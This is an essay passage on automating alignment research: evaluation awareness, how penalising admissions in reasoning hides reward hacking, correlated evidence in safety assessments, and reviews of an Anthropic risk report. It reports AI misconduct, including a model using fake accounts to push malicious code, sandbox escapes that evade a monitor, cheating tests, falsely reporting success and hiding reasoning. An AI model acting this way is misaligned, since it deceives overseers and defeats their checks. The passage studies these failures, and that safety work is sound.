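A figure from Anthropic comes closer to measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an AI investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examined transcripts of audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains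 that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of these changes.

That gap has already led to a dispute between Anthropic and AISI. While AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict the same low rate of misconduct in tests, so telling them apart would require varying how realistic the situation looks and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

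Training should aim for what cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic also asks this of Claude in its written principles, and allows Claude to say when it suspects a test. Training models not to mention tests would be a mistake, since it would repeat Google's accident with a different admission.

Test recognition is causal Goodhart if training has merely taught a model to associate good behaviour with things that look like tests, and adversarial Goodhart if the model behaves well in order to pass. Both are faults in the check, and you can't tell from a low rate of misconduct which one produced it.

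### A true number and a false conclusion

If an automated researcher had run Google's experiment with instructions to reduce reward hacking, and had searched the model's reasoning for words about hacking, it could truthfully report that those words had become 61% rarer. If it concluded that the model now took fewer shortcuts, it would probably be wrong. It could make this mistake without hiding anything or intending to mislead, just by treating the frequency of those words as a measure of how often the model took shortcuts, as its instructions might well encourage.

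A more careful agent might count actual hacks and use the reasoning to find them. In the illustration above, the number it found would fall from 89 to 80, and it would report a 10% improvement even though the total had risen from 100 to 126. On a leaderboard that favours methods for which a monitor finds fewer hacks, a method that makes the model more secretive can beat one that makes it slightly more honest.

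Google avoided the error because it also examined the solutions. An automated researcher could do the same by planting shortcuts whose use is visible in the finished work, as *BAITBENCH* did with a hidden test on which the shortcut fails. It could then count all the hacks, whether or not the model mentioned them, and report separately how many it did mention. Reporting both numbers would help identify a method that leaves hacking unchanged but makes the model less open about it, which makes matters worse because the hacks are harder to find.

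Admissions can also become rarer without being penalised. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe GPT-6 Astra does more of its thinking outside the visible text. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has found its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. Some misconduct never appears in the reasoning at all. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, finds that models often misdescribe their work after reasoning that contains little more than a note to summarise it, with no sign of a plan to deceive. It is unclear whether they mean to deceive or are following a careless habit. In either case, the lack of an admission is weak evidence of good conduct.

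### Keeping a signal for testing

The usual response to these results is to read the model's reasoning but never reward or penalise it. Google follows this rule. Baker and colleagues recommended something similar, even if the model ends up somewhat less capable or less well-behaved, so that people can still monitor its reasoning.

Losing that ability would be harmful, because actions alone can be hard to judge. In another AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The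 monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who report these results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A developer that uses a model's reasoning only for testing can still act on what it finds. If the reasoning reveals that the model ends programs early to avoid tests, the developer can close that loophole and train again. This removes the reward for the shortcut, so the model has no reason to hide it. Penalising mentions of the loophole in the reasoning leaves the reward in place and gives the model a reason to hide the shortcut.

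Keeping a signal out of the reward does not fully protect its independence, however. A developer that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning admits the fewest shortcuts has selected on the signal, and that version may admit fewer partly because it hides them. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty applied throughout training, but an automated researcher could repeat the selection hundreds of times. A penalty for admitting shortcuts in the final answer might also make the reasoning less candid, because the same model writes both.

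### When training on the signal is better

Refusing to train on a good signal also leaves in place misconduct that the developer knows how to reduce. Suppose 20 of 100 possible models take shortcuts, and a detector catches 16 of them with no false alarms. If the developer discards those 16, 4 of the remaining 84 models (4.8%) will take shortcuts. If it instead trains all 16 until they pass, and half become honest while half learn to evade the detector, 12 of the 100 models will take shortcuts. Training would have to make more than 95% of the caught models honest to do better than discarding them.

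But developers can't always throw a model out. It may have taken months to train, and the next one may have the same fault. Compared with using all 100 models as they are, training lowers the number of bad ones from 20 to 12, but the detector can no longer find any of those 12. The developer needs another way to look for them.

Whether training with a lie detector makes models honest depends on how many lies the detector catches and how far training can move the model from its starting point. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this. With one common method of reinforcement learning, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in over 85% of cases. They became honest instead if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Another method, which learns from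 a fixed set of answers and so can't try out ways to evade the detector, kept deception under 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that light pressure on the reasoning helped at first.

Training on a proxy can be the better choice when the proxy is hard to fake, the training pressure is light, and a separate measurement can show whether conduct has improved. Written reasoning is a poor proxy to train on, because a model can easily leave out an admission and developers have few other signals as informative. A benchmark that tests whether a model lies about known facts is a better candidate. In Anthropic's study of ten faults, agents trained models against such benchmarks, and audits kept out of the score found a smaller gain in honesty than the benchmarks did.

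## Judging from many studies whether a model is safe

A developer that sets out to "make the model aligned" eventually has to decide whether it has succeeded. No single test can settle that, so someone has to look at the honesty benchmarks, the audits and the red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and judge whether the model is safe to use. If AI agents take over this job, their research output is that judgement. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

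### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Their argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which they credit to Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A *crisp* task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

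Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they couldn't write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks on which human judgement is consistently wrong in some way, which they call *hard to supervise*. An agent that learns such a task from people's ratings will learn their mistakes too, and the same people are unlikely to notice those mistakes when they review its work.

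Research on making models more capable involves fewer of these tasks, because a benchmark usually measures roughly what the researchers want. In alignment, someone has to judge what a result on a proxy implies about how a model would behave in situations that nobody can safely create. Even work that seems well defined requires similar judgements. A red-teaming agent, for example, has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a scenario and interpret what the model did.

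People can disagree about the last of these even when they agree on the facts. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals, a letter it later walked back, according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But in an assessment that September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An automated researcher summarising these incidents for a safety assessment would have to choose between the two readings or explain why the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

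### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer that uses each generation of agents to help align the next. Before the developer deploys Agent N+1, people and copies of Agent N produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. To justify deployment, the estimated risk must be low and the assessment must be *calibrated*, so that among many agents with an estimated 1% risk, about one in a hundred is scheming.

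At first, agents would run experiments while people chose the targets and drew the overall conclusion. Later, agents would propose their own research directions and write more of the assessment, and people would act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on errors that nobody detects. They set aside two other ways this plan could fail. An early agent could be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, although people would then at least know that they had failed.

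Even a small error rate matters when each agent helps to approve its successor. Suppose each assessment has a 2% chance of approving an agent that is scheming, and these mistakes are independent. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. After the first mistake, a scheming agent would help assess its successor and might sabotage that assessment.

Under this definition, an agent that sometimes games its tests is scheming only if it does so as part of a hidden plan. An assessment could therefore correctly conclude that a model isn't scheming even though the model takes shortcuts its users would object to. If the instruction was to "make the model aligned", readers need to know that the assessment covers only scheming.

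### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to find

Human research contains plenty of errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in automated alignment research may be harder to find.

Training on human approval creates *optimisation pressure* that leaves the errors reviewers miss. Suppose an agent's reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They find 76 and miss 24. Training then cuts the obvious errors to 10 and leaves the 20 subtle ones, so reviewers find 13 and miss 17. Detected errors have fallen by 83%, but undetected errors have fallen by only 29%. If training had also turned 40 obvious errors into subtle ones, reviewers would find 21 and miss 49, so the reports would look cleaner than before training but contain about twice as many undetected errors.

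Agents may also make *alien mistakes*, which people don't think to look for because a human colleague probably wouldn't make them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and leave it where the model under test can see it. Models can also sometimes tell from subtle clues who wrote a text, so a test could reveal its origin in ways no human reviewer would check.

Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their *research is correlated* and the same mistake can turn up in many studies. The *volume of research* makes this worse. An assessment may draw on far more studies than people could have produced, with more complicated links between them, and reviewers under pressure to read quickly will miss more. A solution for a very capable AI may also depend on *arguments that people can't follow*, perhaps because they use concepts that people don't have.

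The evidence for these five reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues show that today's models produce misleading work. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who in 2026 described models overselling incomplete work. This behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks. But these figures measure how often models make errors, not how often reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the errors are currently easy to catch.

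The evidence that models share errors is better. For example, the votes of the nine AI judges together gave about as much information as two independent votes. But human researchers also share training, fashions and assumptions, and nobody has measured which group's errors overlap more on questions about alignment. An experiment could compare the two groups by giving the same reviewers papers by people and by agents, all containing errors that another team had already identified. It would then count how many of the errors the reviewers found in each group's papers.

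### When agents choose the measure

The danger grows when agents design the metrics as well as improve the scores. In the weak-to-strong study, people designed the metric, called performance gap recovered, and could inspect it before the search began. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design such metrics themselves. Those metrics would probably contain more hard-to-spot flaws than human-designed ones, and every later project that used a flawed metric would inherit the flaw.

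Suppose an agent invents an honesty index that counts every true statement in the model's favour and ignores omissions. Fifty other agents then develop training methods that raise the index, and all report their results accurately. A reviewer who checks each report separately will find nothing wrong, because the error is in the index, and the safety assessment will include all fifty results as successes.

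If the methods raise the index without making the model less misleading, the result can be causal Goodhart. The target's wording is at fault if the agents were told only to "improve honesty" and had to decide what honesty meant. It isn't if they were told to prevent every kind of deception, because a judge who applied that target literally would reject a model that misleads by omission.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

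An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Each gives evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but someone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident in that conclusion. The paper doesn't quantify this overconfidence, but a simple example shows how large it can be.

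Suppose that before any tests a model is as likely to be scheming as safe, and that a safe model passes each study with probability 0.9 and a scheming one with probability 0.3. A safe model is then three times as likely to pass, so if the studies are independent, each pass triples the odds that the model is safe. After ten passes the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in 59,000.

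Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model can't tell it is being tested. There is a 20% chance that this assumption is false, in which case a scheming model behaves well and passes each study with probability 0.9, just like a safe one. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then

0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0697

A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. Since the two kinds of model were equally likely at the start, the chance that a model that passes all ten is scheming is 0.0697/(0.0697 + 0.349), or about 1 in 6.

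| Studies, all passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming with a 20% risk of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 17% |

After about five studies, more of the same kind add almost nothing. Even a thousand passes would leave a 1 in 6 chance that the model is scheming, because a scheming model that recognises the tests would pass them as often as a safe one. Passing one further study that doesn't depend on the assumption would lower the chance to 1 in 16. Researchers could also investigate the assumption itself. If that reduced the probability that it is false from 20% to 1%, the ten passes they already have would leave a chance of about 1 in 100.

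The evidence from many studies is weaker almost entirely because the same flaw could affect them all. Suppose instead that each study has an independent 20% chance of being worthless. A scheming model then passes each one with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and after ten passes the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in 2,000. Ten studies with unrelated flaws can still provide strong evidence, even though each is as likely to be flawed as when the flaw is shared.

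Looking at pairs of studies may not reveal the problem. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose three studies rest on three assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being false, and the number of false ones is always odd. Learning whether one assumption is false doesn't change the probability that either of the others is. Yet all three are false a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if the assumptions were independent.

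The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training so as to preserve its goals, all the studies that had ruled this out become invalid at the same time.

Engineers who write safety cases for other systems sometimes draw a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers could do the same. A network would help with known assumptions, but someone still has to supply numbers such as the 20%. Changing that figure to 50% makes the final chance 1 in 3. Basing the assessment on a few key studies would simplify the network, but if an agent picks them, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

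### Goodhart's law in a safety conclusion

Adding up correlated studies as if they were independent misleads people even if nobody has selected or trained anything for a high score, so it is not a case of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law applies when people favour assessments with welcome conclusions.

Suppose the true probability that a model is scheming is 5%, and 20 agents estimate it independently, with errors that typically put them too high or too low by a factor of three. The lowest of the 20 estimates will usually be about 0.6%. A developer whose limit is 1% would deploy the model if it relied on that estimate. This is regressional Goodhart, and taking the median of all 20 would mostly remove it. If the developer trains agents on whether reviewers accept their assessments, an agent may learn to leave out the doubts that lead to rejection. That is adversarial Goodhart if the agent is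 pursuing acceptance, and taking the median won't help if all the agents have learned the same habit.

In both cases, if the stated target was a calibrated estimate, the fault is in the check, because a perfect judge would reject an estimate that was too low.

### Carlsmith's case for automating the work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. His goal is an AI that does this research at least as well as the best human experts, which Leike has called a "minimum viable product" for alignment. People would only need to build an AI researcher that they could trust at about human level, and it could then help with the rest of the problem of aligning superhuman AI.

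People can also judge research by the process that produced it, which Carlsmith distinguishes from evaluating the output itself. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it. Knowing about the source can also change how strong the output is as evidence. A detective may believe a murder suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

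For an automated researcher, evidence about the process could come from its behaviour on problems that people can check. Researchers might train an agent on physics problems of difficulty 1, then test whether its performance carries over to difficulty 2 to estimate how far to trust it at difficulty 3. They could also examine its internal states for signs that it is trying to mislead them. If an output is too hard to judge directly, they could have AIs debate the answer or divide the question into easier parts. Carlsmith thinks these methods probably have limits. A large team of crowd workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however well someone divided it up. But he only needs the methods to work on research at the level of top human experts, which is a much lower standard than evaluating a superintelligence.

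Carlsmith's strongest grounds for optimism come from the record of the empirical sciences. Physicists and biologists have made a great deal of progress even though many of their questions are fuzzy, such as whether an experiment was worth doing or what its result means. He attributes this progress to experiments, which keep testing ideas against new data, and to formal methods such as mathematics. Much alignment research resembles this kind of science, and in some ways its conditions are better, because researchers can look inside a model, change it and rerun experiments at computer speed.

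He is less confident about *conceptual research*, where people cannot run a decisive experiment or check a proof before they need an answer, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where people have a weaker record of reaching agreement. Some alignment research is conceptual, including identifying new threats and writing safety cases.

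But empirical research could help to automate conceptual research. Agents could test debate and other oversight methods on questions that someone can already answer. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. If agents can do empirical research well, they could run a huge number of these experiments and suggest better oversight methods.

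Developers also have commercial reasons to solve these problems, since a company that wants AI to design products or search for cancer treatments must be able to judge the AI's work. Carlsmith adds that the solutions might come too late for alignment if companies automate AI research before other sciences.

### How far the optimism reaches

Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. reach different conclusions, but both recommend testing oversight on problems that experts can solve and other people can't. Both also treat the final safety judgement as partly based on thinking rather than measurement. Carlsmith accepts that even a safety case for the first human-level automated researcher would have to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that this wouldn't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

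The disagreement is mostly about how much success on checkable problems shows about problems that can't be checked. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent meant to learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can easily grade such designs, so its developers train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests ignore misleading omissions, the agent could learn to predict their results very well without learning to detect such omissions. Its developers can't measure how well the skill carries over to designing experiments unless they can already judge the designs. Similarly, good performance at difficulty levels 1 and 2 is evidence about level 3 only if nothing important changes in between. The weak-to-strong study gives some reason for caution, since one method that worked on chat and maths made results worse on coding.

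Debate is weaker when evidence is correlated. It works best when a conclusion depends on a chain of steps and an opponent can point to a broken one. In the example of the ten studies, no single study is wrong. A good opponent could still usefully point out that all ten depend on the assumption that the model doesn't recognise a test. But the judge would then have to decide whether the chance of that assumption being false is 1% or 20%, and debate doesn't help with that decision.

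John Wentworth, in the blog essay on outsourcing alignment research, is more doubtful, because a client who doesn't understand a problem can't tell a good expert from a bad one. Carlsmith partly answers this by arguing that if people could ever solve alignment by themselves, they would have to be able to recognise good work. He concedes that people who judge a human colleague's work usually also know that the colleague is trying to do it well, and that they may lack evidence of this for an AI. The answer also fails if people could never solve alignment by themselves.

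Carlsmith argues that alignment has less room for trial and error than most sciences. If an AI games its evaluation during ordinary capabilities research, a training run may fail and the company can try again. But there may be no second attempt, Carlsmith warns, if the AI games an evaluation in a safety case meant to prevent a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues centre their argument on this concern. They argue that physics slowly corrected its belief in the aether, but a correction that slow could come too late for alignment.

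Iteration still works for many of today's mistakes. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months, and it revised an earlier risk rating, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes. The company could correct its assessment after the fact, but the example also shows that an error can last a long time in a real assessment, even one that people are responsible for.

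### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

The disclosure came in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks from the company's models between February and July 2026 in 186 pages. In it, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report is a real example of an overall safety assessment with the structure that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, in which many uncertain claims support one conclusion.

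Its argument has eight main claims. Among them are that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds. Another claim is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which Anthropic has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims:

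| Source of evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training that produced these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Whether these sources add up to "very unlikely" depends on how far they share assumptions. For example, suppose the first source alone puts the probability at 10%, and each of the other three would cut the remaining odds to a third. If the sources are independent, the probability falls to about 0.4%. If there is a 20% chance that the other three are all uninformative for the same reason, it falls only to about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but a reader might reasonably call both results "very unlikely" even though the second is about six times the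 first.

Studies could share a weakness if models recognise tests and behave better in them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Test recognition was also the main point on which the evaluation group METR (2026) disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The new report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, a small step towards the later stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Because Claude shares much of its training with the models under assessment, its agreement would be weaker evidence than an unrelated reviewer's.

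METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and the training meant to align the models.

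That reason is easier to check than a claim about a model's motives. If a model can't carry out a complicated attack without help, the conclusion holds whether or not it would try. But a model might hide its abilities, or testers might fail to bring them out. The argument also becomes less useful as each new generation of models grows more capable, because an assessment that relies on incapacity provides little evidence about whether alignment training would keep a stronger model safe.

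Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is serious because a method provides little evidence if it usually gives the same answer whether the risk is high or low. Suppose a company's process would conclude "low risk" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. If high and low risk seemed equally likely beforehand, a "low risk" conclusion would reduce the probability of high risk only from 50% to 39%.

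The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. The published case therefore looked stronger than the one they read, though they accepted its conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so their agreement isn't a second, independent assessment of the models. An error in Anthropic's underlying tests could have misled both groups. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. Now that Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators, the reviewers expect future reviews to take place on different terms.

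Reviewers with better access could run their own tests, but they would still need to know which ones to run. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Many people now want outside groups to audit safety claims and verify promises to slow down. Cotra supports that role but thinks the discussion is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could disprove.

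## Whether an exact definition would withstand the pressure

If vague targets cause some of these failures, one response is to give automated researchers a definition so exact that anything satisfying it also meets the intent. Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, calls such a definition a "True Name", a mathematical formulation that keeps working however hard someone optimises for it. He presents the search for True Names as the main reason to work on agent foundations, the theory of what agents and goals are.

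### Zero correlation and zero mutual information

Wentworth's example is a secure electronic device that gives off a faint radio signal. Its designers don't want an eavesdropper to learn anything about the device's internal signals, so they give the radio signal zero correlation with those signals. A clever eavesdropper still extracts information with more complicated statistics. If the designers had made the *mutual information* zero instead, the eavesdropper would have learned nothing from the radio signal.

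A radio signal can have zero correlation with an internal signal and still reveal information about it. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal is Y = X². X and XY, which equals X³, both average 0, so the correlation is exactly 0. But an eavesdropper who picks up Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who picks up Y = 1 knows that it is −1 or 1. The eavesdropper's best guess about X is right two thirds of the time, compared with one third without the radio signal.

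Mutual information measures how much seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Three equally likely values amount to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. Y = 1 occurs two thirds of the time and leaves two equally likely values, which is 1 bit, while Y = 0 leaves no uncertainty. On average 0.667 bits remain, so

I(X;Y) = 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits

Zero correlation only rules out predicting X from Y with a straight line, but an eavesdropper can try any formula. Zero mutual information means that X and Y are independent, so the result of any formula applied to Y is also independent of X, and searching longer for a formula doesn't help.

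An automated researcher told to "remove deception" also searches, but over training methods instead of formulas. In the car dealer example, "make no false statements" is like zero correlation because it blocks one way of misleading the buyer and the agent finds another. If people had a True Name for deception, they could let the agent search indefinitely, since any method that met the definition would be one they wanted.

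### Which concepts need a definition

Wentworth starts from a simple plan in which people label an AI's behaviour good or bad and train the AI on those labels. People will sometimes label bad behaviour good, so the AI will learn to do what looks good to them. An exact definition of human values would solve this problem. A definition of something that reliably points to those values, or of a substitute such as *corrigibility* (roughly, accepting correction), might also solve it.

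The AI may also learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere. If researchers could define *goal* and *optimiser* exactly, they could inspect a trained model for an optimiser with the wrong goal. Those definitions depend on others, including the definition of an agent's world model. Even to define "Alice wants an apple" exactly, researchers would have to specify what connects the apple in Alice's mind to a real one.

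Exactness alone would not enable a definition to withstand the pressure. MASK's definition of a lie is formal, but a model can comply with it while misleading people by omission. Wentworth's "acid test" for a definition is to show, by proof and experiment, that systems that meet it also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

### What the guarantee covers

Readers of the essay disputed the example. One pointed out that nobody can confirm from a finite sample that mutual information is zero. If two unrelated coins both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from those flips is 0.918 bits, as in the example above, although the true value is 0.

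Wentworth replied that a good approximation is enough, provided it is good everywhere. Let u be the true value of an option and û the proxy, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If a is the option with the highest û and b the one with the highest u, then

u(a) ≥ û(a) − ε ≥ û(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

If an honesty score from 0 to 100 were never wrong by more than 3 points, the top-scoring model would be at most 6 points less honest than the most honest one. But this guarantee holds only if the score is that accurate for every model, including the strange ones that turn up only in a long search. A score that is accurate on a hundred ordinary models may be off by 50 points on one that has learned to be evasive.

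Another reader objected that even if the radio signal has zero mutual information with the key, an eavesdropper with a second source of information may still learn the key. Suppose the key is a single bit, and the device's power use is high (1) or low (0) at random. The radio signal is 0 when the key and the power use match and 1 when they differ. Neither the radio signal nor the power use alone has any mutual information with the key, but anyone who records both can work out the key. The designers' mathematics was correct, but their model left out power use.

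A guarantee therefore holds only for the system as modelled. It is still worth having, because it rules out every attack within the model, including those nobody has thought of. If a device leaks despite a proof that it can't, its designers know that one of their assumptions is false.

The readers also disagreed about how close to perfect a plan must be. One thought small flaws were acceptable as long as no intelligent adversary was trying to exploit them, just as engineers can add lead shielding until a leak is too small to matter. Another answered that the aim is to build AI that is on people's side, so small flaws needn't be fatal. But an automated researcher can exploit a small flaw without being hostile. In the weak-to-strong study, agents given a score to maximise extracted test labels from the evaluator.

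### Whether deception has a True Name

One success with mutual information doesn't show that every concept has such a definition. Wentworth also cites force, temperature and probability, which were all vague intuitions until someone found the right formulation. His critics think human values are different. A person's preferences contradict one another and rest partly on false beliefs, so it is unclear what an exact version of them would be. If the AI instead aims for whatever the person will approve of afterwards, it has a reason to brainwash them into approving.

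Wentworth answers that a subject often looks messy until someone finds the right concepts. The value of a nail is complicated, but competition and reputation lead factories to make good nails, and economic theory describes the conditions under which this works. A critic replied that those conditions fail if the factory owner is clever enough, which is what worries people about advanced AI. Wentworth is still partly right, because knowing when a method will fail is better than finding out afterwards.

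Deception may be easier to define than human values, because part of it concerns what a listener comes to believe, which probability theory can describe. But a definition also has to specify which omissions matter, and that depends on what the listener cares about. A car buyer, for example, needs to hear about a cracked engine but not the serial numbers of the tyres.

### Theory without experiments

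A related debate in 2026 was over whether agent foundations needs more contact with real AI systems. *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a blog post from that year, complains that the field builds theories on top of theories without stating its assumptions. Some readers replied that theory is the only option because nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Others thought that today's systems offer clues to what later ones will be like. One reader noted that since 2014 the field has been developing mathematics meant to apply to any agent, and asked why nobody had used it to analyse current language models. That question is hard to dismiss because a theory of all agents should apply to existing ones.

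*Bunk in AF* rejects the call for "more empirical grounding" as meaningless. It argues that either agent foundations can succeed without experiments or it isn't a real field, in which case the experiments belong to some other subject. The theory of computation is the obvious model for a field that succeeds without experiments. According to *Agent foundations*, an essay from 2025, once researchers had a useful definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without checking against reality. But the essay also doubts that Archimedes could have worked out the theory, even though in principle he only had to think.

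This suggests that *Bunk in AF* presents too stark a choice. Arriving at a good definition may require experience even if proving things from it does not, and Wentworth's acid test requires experiments as well as proofs. The field has produced no True Name that an automated researcher could use in place of "remove deception". *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* argues that none of the field's progress makes the goal feel closer, but concedes that nobody has shown that it is impossible.

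### Exact statements of the wrong problem

In mathematics, AI agents do have exact targets. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements, maintained by Google DeepMind and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Someone has to translate each problem from ordinary mathematical prose, and the result may not match the original meaning, an error the paper calls a *misformalisation*. Contributors have fixed 291 of these. In 48%, the translator had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition, and in 35% the translator had overlooked a quirk of Lean, such as its natural numbers including 0.

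In one case, the flaw was in the published problem. Problem 728 in a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős asks how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. (The expression a! means 1 × 2 × … × a.) The Lean version followed the published wording, which asked for a and b larger than εn, with a + b larger than n + C log n. For any ε below 1, setting a and b equal to n gives a correct but uninteresting answer. Both products are then n! × n!, so one divides the other, and a + b − n equals n, which exceeds C log n once n is large enough. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, which rules out this answer when n is large.

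The problem later became the first on the list that people regarded as fully solved by AI without human help. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof, which came from GPT-5.2 Pro and the theorem-proving system Aristotle. The question was vague, and the AI's first proof settled only one reading of it. The AI proved the intended version after people had worked out what that was.

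In another case, DeepMind's AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős problem 918, which helped reveal an ambiguity in the draft. The draft asked for an infinite network in which every part of a certain uncountable size needs exactly a countable infinity of colours to give linked points different colours. The intended condition was "at most". With "exactly", no such network can exist. If countably many colours are enough for an uncountable set of points, one colour must cover uncountably many of them. No two of those points are linked, so they form a part that needs only one colour.

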